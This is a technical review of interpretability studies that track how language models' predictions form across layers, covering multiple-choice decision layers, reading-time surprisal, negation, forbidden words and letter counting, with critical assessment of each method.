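The steepest step depends only on the size of one change, wherever it falls on the curve. After layer 2, the word still has a probability of only 0.7 per cent. The settling layer depends on how the words rank, so the small step that takes the word past its rival matters more than the large one before it. The threshold percentage is arbitrary, and lowering it from 90 to 50 moves the result from layer 8 to layer 2. The centroid uses the whole curve, but it can fall at a layer where nothing changes. If half the change occurs in the first layer and half in the last, the centroid is in the middle.

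### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* applies a steepest-step rule to multiple-choice questions. At every layer, the researchers decoded the last position with the logit lens and ranked the four option letters by score. They then took the letter that wins at the output and averaged its rank over all questions. If $\bar r_\ell$ is this average at layer $\ell$, the hard decision layer is

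$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell\,\big(\bar r_{\ell-1}-\bar r_\ell\big).$$

Rank 1 is the best, so an answer improves when its rank number falls. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the layer where the eventual answer's rank worsens the most. But its text describes the steepest fall in rank, and its results fit that description.

The experiment covered four instruction-tuned models and four datasets, with 100 questions from each dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the results were:

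| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of eventual answer, before and at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54, 1.52 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45, 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97, 1.36 |

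Qwen's accuracy rises from chance to its final level. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether "before" and "after" refer to two adjacent layers or to averages over all the layers on either side, but the ranks resolve this for Qwen. An average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that the option Qwen finally chose already ranked first on about 99 of them at layer 25, so accuracy there must be within about 0.01 of the final 0.86.

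"Hard decision" describes the other models less well. At layer 18 of Llama, the final answer had an average rank of 1.52 across the 100 questions, which adds up to 52 places below first. Each question can contribute at most three places, so a different letter still ranked first on at least 18 questions.

The layer is also less fixed than the paper suggests. Qwen's layer stayed at 25 and Mistral's at 20 on all four datasets, but Llama's moved from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and Granite's moved from 32 to 33. Llama's steepest fall in rank on SuperGPQA was about half as large as on CommonsenseQA (0.53 against 1.02). With 100 questions and several falls of modest size, the location of the steepest one could easily be due to chance. The paper describes the layer as unaffected by fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning moved Llama's layer on SuperGPQA back to 18.

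The hard decision layer comes at a smaller relative depth in larger models. It is 56 per cent of the way through the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 80 per cent of the way through the 2-billion-parameter Granite. Four models from four developers are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. Relative depth is also a coarser measure in shallower networks. One layer covers 8 per cent of a 12-layer network but only 2 per cent of a 48-layer one, so the same gradual rise produces larger steps in the 12-layer network.

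#### How averaging changes the step

An average over questions can hide sharp steps. Suppose the eventual answer jumps from third place to first in a single layer on every question, but that layer varies evenly from 16 to 25 across questions. The average rank then improves gradually, by 0.2 per layer over ten layers, with no visible step.

Averaged ranks can also make a gradual change look like a sharp step. Suppose that on every question the eventual answer trails each of its three rivals by 1.8 logits at layer 20 and gains 0.5 on them per layer. It ranks last through layer 23 and first at layer 24, so the average rank drops from 4 to 1 in one layer, even though the answer gains the same amount at every layer.

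Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, observed both a sharp step and a gradual change in the same states. Rana gave four models 2,256 factual questions. For each answer, such as Argentina, Rana averaged the states of the questions that received it, then checked whether the states of new questions were closest to the average for their own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of new questions that were closest to their own answer's average rose from 32 per cent at layer 14 to 71 per cent at layer 15. A continuous measure, the distance between the averages relative to the scatter around them, also rose fastest around that point but kept rising for about ten more layers.

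Rana defines the onset as the first layer where the share has covered half the distance from chance to its peak. Across the models, the onset was between 47 and 71 per cent of the way through the network. Unlike the hard decision layer, the onset has support from an intervention. For wrongly answered questions, Rana shifted the model's states by the difference between the average state for the right answer and the average for the wrong one. Before the onset, this corrected at most 1 per cent of the answers. At 90 per cent of depth it corrected 83 to 97 per cent, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2 to 4 per cent. Success grew with depth after the onset, so the onset marks where the shifts begin to work rather than where the answer is complete.

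### Choosing an option and producing its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to find the right option and then produce its letter. The hard decision layer is computed from letter scores at the last position, so it may be where the model converts an option it has already chosen into a letter. This would explain why letter accuracy is near chance before that layer. It would also explain why the layer barely depends on the subject of the questions or the number of options, since the conversion is the same task each time.

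*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied this conversion, known as symbol binding, with a task that requires little else. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours beside the letters A to D. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the researchers replaced the state at the last position with the state from a prompt that had the correct colour beside a different letter. Replacing the state at layer 24 switched the output to the other letter, but replacing it at earlier layers did not. The decoded letter scores, however, rose most at layers 26 and 29. A steepest-step rule would therefore pick a layer two to five layers after the one where patching first changes the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that it takes the network a couple of layers to turn the information into higher scores for the letter.

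Less common labels changed the layer at which the prediction settled. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The correct label took over only at layer 29, and patching was also decisive only from that layer. Layer 29 also mattered when the researchers replaced letters with numbers and kept the correct option in the same position. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

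Measuring at the last position may be too late to see the model choose an option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also examined earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to predict which of four options the model would choose. The probes could do this in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer".

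These probes might have been detecting either the winning option or its letter, because the two always went together in training. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters while keeping the options in order, and retested the probes. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in late layers, they identified the new letter but not the position. This supports the view that the model first selects an option and later finds its letter.

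Interventions only partly confirmed this. Replacing the part of the state that the probes use had almost no effect at the line break after the options, but a strong effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. Replacing the whole state at the line breaks after the relevant options restored between 70 and 102 per cent of the lost logit for the original answer in seven of eight conditions. Those states evidently affect the output, but the model may use different directions from the ones the probes found.

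The evidence suggests that the hard decision layer is a late step in producing the letter, although neither study tested that layer directly. The jump in letter scores could also be an artefact of the logit lens, like the one in the jet classifier. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) report that the second half of a model begins with a transition in which its states become more aligned with the output vocabulary. All four hard decision layers are in the second half, so this transition could produce the jump if it happens at one layer. Repeating the experiment with a tuned lens would help to rule this out.

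An untrained network would be another useful control. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) reports that the top-ranked token settles first, then the second, then the third, and that this order also appears in an untrained network. This may be because the highest of many random scores tend to be further apart than those in the middle, so later updates are less likely to reorder them. The same effect may partly explain why *The Hard Decision Layer* found that the winning letter was more stable than the other letters after the decision, but it would not explain a large step at one particular layer.

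### Surprisal and reading times

Reading times provide an external test. People spend longer on words that are hard to predict, and a language model's surprisal accounts for part of this extra time. Last-layer surprisal fits reading times worse for large models than for small ones, even though large models predict text better.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found that the last layer often wasn't the best predictor of human reading times. They decoded every layer of 21 models and added each layer's surprisal to a regression that already included word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words. To compare networks of 6 to 64 layers, they divided each network's depth into fifths and averaged the improvements in log-likelihood within each fifth. The figures below, in thousandths, are for one set of stories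 that people read in two ways.

| Fifth of the network | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Maze task | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |

In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. In the Maze task, they choose between two possible next words, which forces them to use the context. The layers that best predict reading times in the two tasks lie near opposite ends of the network, although the text is the same. Kuribayashi and colleagues found a similar contrast between fast and slow measures on other texts. When they used the best layer, larger models generally fit the human data at least as well as smaller ones.

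The researchers' own analysis suggests that early layers may fit quick reading because both depend mainly on nearby words. Surprisal from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone, while later layers take in more context. This is a simpler explanation than a match between early layers and early moments in human reading. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from whole state vectors rather than from surprisal. In English, vectors from early layers predicted a reader's first fixations on a word better than surprisal did, but surprisal remained competitive or better for total reading time, and the results varied between languages. The best-fitting layer also depends on the type of text. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a later result from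 Kuribayashi's group, in which shallow layers fitted natural reading better and deep layers fitted difficult sentence structures better.

The decoder can also change which layers fit best. For one dataset of the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the best fit came from the first fifth of the network under the logit lens and the last fifth under the tuned lens. The tuned-lens average covers only 14 of the 21 models, which may explain some of the difference.

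### Resolution depth

Kuribayashi and colleagues looked for the best layer for a whole dataset. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, instead gave every word its own depth. Their measure, resolution depth, is the centroid of the change in the word's surprisal. With $s_i$ as the surprisal decoded after layer $i$ of $L$,

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i-s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}|s_i-s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i=\frac{i-\tfrac12}{L}.$$

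Each step counts in proportion to its size, and its position is the midpoint between two layers. In the eight-layer example, $D$ is 0.40. Dividing by $L$ makes networks of different depths comparable, so a change spread evenly over the layers gives 0.5 regardless of depth.

If the curve only ever falls, and $\bar s$ is its average height over depth, the formula simplifies to

$$D = \frac{\bar s - s_L}{s_0-s_L}.$$

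Two words can therefore start and end at the same surprisal but still differ in $D$ because one stays unpredictable through more of the network. Riccio and Maturo chose the centroid because a 90 per cent threshold hardly distinguished between words. Surprisal decoded with the tuned lens keeps changing up to the output, and 60 to 89 per cent of words, depending on the model, reached the threshold in the top fifth of the network.

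Riccio and Maturo tested the measure on 81,957 words from eight English reading corpora, using ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. They started with a regression that included word length and frequency, final-layer surprisal and entropy, total change across layers, and surprisal from the best single layer. They then added $D$ for the current and previous words and measured the improvement on held-out text.

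The average gain in log-likelihood was 0.26 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per word, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.40, or about 21 nats over the whole collection. The gain was about 2 per cent of that from final-layer surprisal and 30 per cent of that from entropy. Words that resolved later took longer to read, as did the words after them. At equal surprisal, the late-resolving words tended to be shorter and more common, such as "and" and "in".

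#### How general the gain is

The pooled figure weights every word equally, and two corpora supply 72 per cent of the words. Riccio and Maturo also fitted a random-effects model, which treats the eight corpora as a sample and estimates the average gain across corpora of this kind. That estimate was only 0.07 millinats (interval −0.42 to 0.56) and did not differ significantly from zero. GPT-2's gain almost vanished without the OneStop corpus, and Pythia's was no longer significant without Natural Stories. OPT's gain remained significant without either.

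Part of the problem is that fitting two useless coefficients lowers the held-out log-likelihood by roughly $1/n$ nats per word in a corpus of $n$ words. In the smallest corpus, with 1,305 words, that is about 0.77 millinats, or three times the pooled gain. To allow for this, Riccio and Maturo recalculated $D$ after shuffling the order of the layers below the output, which kept the number of coefficients the same. The shuffled measure gave no gain. The real measure beat it in seven of the eight corpora, by a random-effects mean of 0.23 (0.03 to 0.44). This is good evidence that $D$ carries some information, but adding it to a regression on a small new corpus could still make the predictions worse.

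Four untrained networks decoded with the logit lens also gave no gain (−0.03), while trained models decoded the same way gave a gain of 0.22. But most of that gain came from the first step after the embedding, and without that step it fell to 0.01. The main result therefore depends on the tuned lens, which had no untrained comparison. The released tuned lenses are poorly trained, according to a later version of the paper that introduced them, so the size of the effect could change with better ones.

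#### The other rules on the same words

Riccio and Maturo also ran the test with rules that pick out a single layer.

| Measure added to the regression | Gain (millinats per word) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution depth | 0.257 | 0.001 |
| Layer of the largest drop | 0.014 | 0.38 |
| Prediction depth | −0.004 | 0.52 |
| Layer from which surprisal stays within 10 per cent of its range from the final value | −0.013 | 0.63 |
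| Average surprisal over all layers | 0.137 | 0.003 |

None of the single-layer rules improved the predictions, but resolution depth did, even when the regression already included one of those rules. This is probably because a small change in the curve can make a single-layer rule pick a distant layer, while a centroid shifts only slightly.

The last row makes it less clear that timing is what matters. Average surprisal barely depends on the order of the layers, yet it gave about half the gain of resolution depth. Once it was in the regression, resolution depth added only 0.10 millinats, which was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Readers may slow down because a word takes more computation to predict, or the intermediate layers may help estimate how predictable the word was to a human reader. To distinguish these explanations, Riccio and Maturo propose using texts that vary the computation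 a prediction needs while keeping the word's final probability fixed.

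## Negation: a wrong answer that rises and then falls

A curve for one word after one prompt includes any bias the decoder has for that word. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) removes much of this bias by comparing two prompts that call for opposite answers. The study covers 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It mainly uses 278 minimal pairs, in which a small difference between the two prompts, such as a "not" or a different stated value, reverses the correct answer. Deng found that models often lean towards the wrong answer in the middle layers and recover later, and named this pattern the wrong-dip.

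### Subtracting one prompt from the other

To illustrate the method, take the prompts "The door is not open. The door is" and "The door is not closed. The door is". At each layer, let $m_\ell$ be the logit of "closed" minus the logit of "open". Suppose this margin has two parts, an effect $e_\ell$ of the prompt and a lean $b_\ell$ that is the same after any prompt, for instance because "open" is the more common word. The difference-in-differences (DiD) is then

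$$D_\ell = m_\ell^{(1)} - m_\ell^{(2)} = \big(e_\ell^{(1)}+b_\ell\big)-\big(e_\ell^{(2)}+b_\ell\big) = e_\ell^{(1)}-e_\ell^{(2)}.$$

The lean cancels out. The value is positive when switching prompts moves the preference in the right direction and negative when it moves the preference in the wrong one. In the following invented ten-layer network, the decoder always favours "open" by 1.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
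|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after "not open" | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Margin after "not closed" | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| DiD | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Deng takes two numbers from the DiD curve. The dip is the furthest the curve moves in the wrong direction between 25 and 90 per cent of depth. Here it is 1.6, at layer 5. The commit depth is the position of the last layer that disagrees with the output, which here is layer 7, a depth of 0.7. The dip resembles CoM, but CoM would be 1.8 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, because the lean towards "open" exaggerates the first prompt's reversal and hides the second's.

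If the DiD is negative at a layer, the decoder must have at least one of the two answers wrong there. An answer can also be wrong when the DiD is positive, as at layer 8, where the DiD is already 1.2 but the decoder would output "open" for both prompts.

The same gap occurs at the output of real models. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. A model counts as sensitive to negation on a pair if adding the negation shifts its preference the right way, which is the same as a positive DiD at the last layer. The models were sensitive on 95 to 98 per cent of pairs but answered only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts correctly, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". A DiD curve can therefore end above zero even when the model gets about half of its negated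 prompts wrong.

The meaning of a dip also depends on how the two prompts differ. A network that boosts any word it has just read would favour "open" after "not open" and "closed" after "not closed", which would produce a dip even if the network didn't process "not". If the prompts were "The door is open" and "The door is not open", both would mention the same word and the boost would cancel, so a dip would be harder to explain by repetition.

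### The dip under different decoders

Deng repeated the measurement with other decoders. The dip shrank with a tuned lens trained on the task's own prompts and returned with one trained on general text. A lens trained on the task's prompts can learn to predict the later correction, so the smaller dip is weak evidence that the middle layers already represented the correct answer.

The second check is stronger evidence against the raw logit lens. Deng moved intermediate states into a separate run and let the model's own layers process them. Llama-3-8B's dip was 0.72 under the raw lens but only 0.023 with transplanted states. A general preference for one word can't explain this discrepancy, because the DiD has already removed it. The lens must be incorrectly decoding the part of the state that differs between the prompts, as it would if later layers rotated that part before the output.

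The choice of method changes which model looks worse. On held-out items from a later training experiment, the raw lens gave dips of 0.72 for Llama-3-8B and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, while transplantation gave 0.05 and 0.13. Deng concludes that comparisons between model families should use transplantation.

#### How a transplant works

The method comes from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). It is a form of activation patching in which the state from a source prompt replaces a placeholder's state in a target prompt. The target prompt is written to bring out what the inserted state contains. In one example, the target prompt asked for descriptions of named things, and the inserted state came from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". When the state came from either of the first two layers of Vicuna 13B, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. When it came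 from layer 5, the model described a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and when it came from layer 6, Diana herself.

One way to read the next word is to use a target prompt that repeats random tokens. In four models, from layer 10 upwards, this method recovered the model's eventual top word more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens did. Below layer 10, it did no better than the logit lens.

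Once the state is moved, the remaining layers can't look up anything more in the source prompt. They can still add knowledge of their own, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the output may contain information that the state didn't store. A dip and the absence of a dip are therefore not equally strong evidence. If a state from the middle of the network produces the wrong answer, the later layers could not correct that answer without the rest of the source prompt. If it produces the right answer, the state may already have favoured that answer, or the later layers may have corrected a wrong one.

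The method also assumes that the target run uses the inserted state. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, took the state for "broccoli" from a prompt about purple broccoli and inserted it into a question about colour. The model still answered "green". Across four models, answers matched the source prompt 12 to 28 per cent less often for objects with a strong usual colour than for other objects. Gong and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting a multiple of the logits the model gives when the question names the object and nothing is inserted.

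The DiD already cancels any fixed preference in the target prompt, because it affects both transplants equally. But the DiD is also zero if the inserted states don't affect the target run. Llama's 0.023 could therefore mean that the readout is insensitive, rather than that the model reaches the right answer without first favoring the wrong one. States from the last few layers can serve as a control, since they should produce a large positive DiD if the readout works.

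### Silencing the last layers

According to Deng, the middle layers are often wrong and the late layers correct the answer. If so, removing the late layers should bring the wrong answers back. But silencing the last 15 per cent of blocks reduced accuracy on negation only from 0.98 to 0.95. The effect was clearer on role binding, a second task in which the model must keep track of who did what to whom. There, 29.3 per cent of items with a large dip flipped to the wrong answer, compared with 3.4 per cent of items with a small dip.

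The small loss on negation is consistent with where the curves recover. The average commit depth was 0.48 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.52 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. On a typical item, then, the lean toward the wrong answer ends around the middle of the network, long before the blocks that Deng silenced. Role binding had deeper commit points and dips three to six times as large (0.47 against 0.16 in Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, 0.29 against 0.05 in Llama), so more of its items still depend on the last blocks, and "late rescue" describes it better than it describes negation.

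The role-binding result also depends on the logit lens more than it appears to. Silencing the last blocks gives the same output as applying the lens at 85 per cent of depth, and Zhou and colleagues similarly describe the lens as zeroing the later layers' outputs. An item therefore flips in this experiment exactly when the lens gives the wrong answer at that depth. The window for measuring the dip extends to 90 per cent, so a dip measured with the lens partly includes the outcome it predicts. Ending the window at 60 per cent would make the test fairer, and measuring the dip by transplantation would avoid most of the overlap.

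#### Low final margins

High-dip items might flip just because the model was less confident about them. Any damage can easily overturn a narrow final lead, whatever happened in the middle layers.

Deng's comparison of different kinds of damage is evidence against this as a full explanation. High-dip items were three to seven times as likely to flip when Deng compressed late layers to a lower rank, dropped blocks or pruned the network's structure. But the dip did not predict the flips caused by quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits. The size of the final margin predicted those flips better, with a correlation of −0.30 to −0.35, against 0.06 to 0.12 for the dip. If the dip were only another sign of a narrow margin, it should have predicted both kinds of failure. However, the quantization correlations rest on very few failures, since 4-bit quantization flipped only one to four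 of about 270 items. The most direct way to separate the explanations is to compare high-dip and low-dip items with equal final margins.

A training experiment shows that other things matter besides the dip. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B once on correct answers alone and once with an added penalty on wrong-direction margins between 30 and 85 per cent of the network's depth. The last column gives accuracy after low-rank compression of the middle layers.

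| Qwen2.5-7B | Dip by transplantation | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.230 | 0.967 | 0.696 |
| Trained on answers only | 0.378 | 1.000 | 0.872 |
| Trained with the dip penalty | 0.068 | 0.996 | 0.943 |

The penalty gave the smallest dip and the most robust model. It beat training on answers alone in all three random seeds, and the difference was significant in two. But training on answers alone also made the model much more robust, even though its dip grew by almost two thirds. Something other than a smaller dip must explain that gain, and larger final margins are an obvious candidate.

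#### Self-repair

Self-repair is the compensation that can hide a component's importance under ablation. *The Hydra Effect* describes an example in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 pushed the top answer up more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer, also lowered it less.

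Such self-repair cannot explain why silencing hardly hurt negation. Only layers after the damage can compensate for it, and Deng silenced everything up to the output. That left only the final normalisation, which cannot change which of two answers leads. Self-repair could occur after other kinds of damage, such as compressing middle layers, because intact layers follow. Low-dip items may survive such damage partly because later layers compensate for it more successfully on those items.

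A related effect could still have kept the loss small. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components behind self-repair are already working against the answer in an undamaged network. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons per model that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They then changed these core neurons' signal in steps and measured the contribution of each later component $r$, which followed a straight line:

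$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral between true and false, and −1 when the neurons take their values from the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 components, and negative in 52 of those 68. A component with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal therefore weakens the opposition, which looks like a repair even though no repair mechanism has switched on.

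Two of the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues highlight are in the very last layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In its normal state, the one in Qwen lowers the correct verdicts by 5.7 nats, summed over a true and a false statement, out of a total of 18.8. Silencing the last 15 per cent of a network removes counterweights like these along with any layers that help. The fall from 0.98 to 0.95 is therefore a net effect, and the late layers may contribute more to the right answer than it suggests.

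Some reversal between layers is normal even without damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that layers write on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. This opposition between neighbours could make any layer-by-layer curve zigzag, so a one-layer drop on a negated prompt may have nothing to do with negation. But it doesn't readily explain a dip that lasts many layers.

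### Differences between model families

Deng also compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version. In Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters, instruction tuning enlarged the dip measured by transplant, most of all at 32 billion. The smaller models showed little change. In Llama-3-8B, the tuned version had a smaller dip than the base model. The tuned version of Qwen3-8B also had a smaller dip, but the difference was not significant. The effect in Mistral-7B fell between those in Qwen2.5 and Llama.

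In another experiment, Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse their preferences. Both did so perfectly at the output within 150 steps. Qwen's commit depth moved from 0.52 to 0.64 and a dip of 1.13 remained, as if late layers were overriding an old preference still in place. Llama's commit depth moved slightly earlier, from 0.44 to 0.41, which suggests a change in the middle layers. Deng attributes such differences to the developers' training recipes, but the comparison includes only one Llama model and one Mistral model, so it is hard to separate the recipe from the architecture and the pretraining data.

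### When the later push is towards the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues found that, in their prompts, middle layers often computed the negation correctly and later attention layers then promoted the wrong answer, almost the reverse of late layers correcting an error. To test this, they restricted attention heads from a chosen layer onwards so that the last position could attend only to itself and the first token. At the best layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best layer on the same prompts.

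They also traced how the correct answer arises in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. By layer 4, the state at the negated word already showed whether "not" preceded it. Attention around layer 14 then wrote a representation of the opposite, such as "solid" for "not gas", at the last position. When decoded with the logit lens, attention outputs promoted words related to the whole negated phrase in more than 80 per cent of examples and lowered words related to the rejected concept in just over 30 per cent. The network thus handles "not gas" more by promoting words related to solids than by suppressing words related to gases. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) finds that negation is processed mainly in layers 4 to 6 of 12.

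The heads that most harmed Llama's answers were around layer 17, 53 per cent of the way through the network. Zhou and colleagues count that as late, but it is well inside the window where Deng looks for a dip. Both studies may therefore describe a push towards the wrong answer near the middle of the network. Deng's models answered almost every item correctly, so later layers must have overcome any push. With Zhou and colleagues' prompts, the push often persisted to the output.

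### Forbidden words

An instruction not to say a word creates a similar conflict, because it has to mention the word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* measured the probability of forbidden words in nine models. It found that unrelated meaningful text made the forbidden word rebound most, while repetition helped suppress it.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) followed this conflict through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and asked the model not to use that word. When the word's probability without this instruction was below 0.2, the model still used it in 9 per cent of samples. When that probability was above 0.8, the model used the word in 46 per cent.

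Under the logit lens, the forbidden word stayed near zero probability until about layer 20, then rose steeply in failures and more gently in successes. The ban lowered the word's final probability from 0.30 to 0.08 in successes but only from 0.71 to 0.66 in failures. These averages correspond to falls of about 1.6 and 0.2 in log-odds, so the difference isn't an artefact of the probability scale. Selection explains part of it, however, because a run counts as a failure when the model says the word, which is more likely where the ban had little effect.

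Rana attributes the suppression to attention and the push towards the word to the MLPs. In the last layer, the MLP added 0.39 to the word's probability in failures and 0.10 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.13 and 0.05. The same push changes a probability more when it is near 50 per cent, so the MLP's influence may differ less between failures and successes than these figures suggest. The figures for successes are also inconsistent with the curve. The word's probability can't end at 0.08 if the final MLP has just added 0.10, so the two averages can't describe the same runs.

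The paper classes 87.5 per cent of failures as priming, which mostly means that the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not". But among prompts with a strong pull towards the word, its share of attention was 0.205 in failures and 0.200 in successes, while the negation's share was 0.141 and 0.142. Attention to the forbidden word therefore barely distinguishes failures from successes.

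To test causation, Rana took 769 prompts with a strong pull and replaced the state at each layer with the state from a run without the ban. Replacements up to layer 22 made the forbidden word less likely, and those from layer 24 onwards made it more likely, by up to 0.07. Rana concludes that layers 23 to 27 drive the failures. A simpler explanation for the late effect is that a state from a late layer of the unbanned run already contains that run's answer, so inserting it restores the word whichever layers produced it. Replacing only the late MLPs' outputs would test whether those MLPs cause the model to break the ban.

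## Counting and false examples: a right answer that fades before the output

In *Wrong Before Right*, late layers mostly correct errors from the middle of the network. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for letter counting, with the middle layers encoding the right count and the last layers suppressing it.

A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", which should continue with "3". Datta and colleagues ran 10,000 such prompts, split equally among correct counts of 1, 2 and 3. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested scored close to that. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to almost everything, which is right for a third of the prompts. Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the counts. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions did little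 better.

### Reading the count with a probe

Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and layer. Like the probe for particle jets, it is a separate classifier that reads the network's internal states. It multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per possible count, and the row with the highest score gives the prediction:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\,(Wh)_c$$

The unembedding scores tokens the same way, but its rows are learned during ordinary next-token training, while the probe's rows are learned from examples labelled with the right count.

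At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes that read single tokens exceeded 90 per cent in the early layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, accuracy stayed below 80 per cent. So some information about the count is lost by the end of the prompt, but far more remains than one would guess from the model's answers.

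No word appeared in both the training and the test set, so the probes could not succeed on the test set by memorising words. But "distribution" could still be in one set and "distributions" in the other, and a probe that relied on their similarity would get the count right without any general information about letters. Keeping related words in the same set would rule this out.

### The probability gap

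To find where the count is lost, Datta and colleagues used two measures. One is a logit difference, which compares the right count with the average of its two strongest rivals, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The other is the probability gap between the token the model finally outputs and the right count:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{correct}} - \tfrac12\,(z_{r_1}+z_{r_2}), \qquad \Delta_p = P(\text{output token}) - P(\text{correct})$$

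Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the gap at each layer, averaged over about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened the gap by about 7.5 percentage points, and the final attention heads by only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final MLP added 8 points, the final attention heads 9, and the MLP one layer earlier 4. Datta and colleagues conclude that these parts, which they call negative components, override a correct count.

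The gap can mislead because it compares the correct answer with the token the model eventually outputs. That token is the most probable one at the last layer, so the gap there cannot be negative, and it must be positive on prompts the model answers wrongly. In earlier layers, the eventual output token need not be more probable than the correct answer. The average gap will therefore tend to rise towards the last layer even in a network that never computed the count.

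Suppose a network cannot count, and that just before its final MLP it gives "1", "2" and "3" a probability of one third each. The MLP then adds noise unrelated to the prompt, which changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 in random order. The right count still averages one third over all prompts, so the MLP has not suppressed it. But on the prompts the network gets wrong, the right count averages 0.30 and the output token always has 0.40. The gap between them has grown by 10 points, more than in Llama. Such a network would also spread its answers about evenly, as Llama nearly does.

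The gap can grow even while the right count becomes more probable. If the output token rises from 0.012 to 0.30 and the right count from 0.008 to 0.20, the gap widens from 0.4 to 10 points, although both tokens have become 25 times as probable and the log-odds between them haven't changed. This could easily happen in the last layers, where a model often shifts probability from unrelated tokens to plausible answers. So the 7.5 points don't measure how much probability the MLP removed from the right count.

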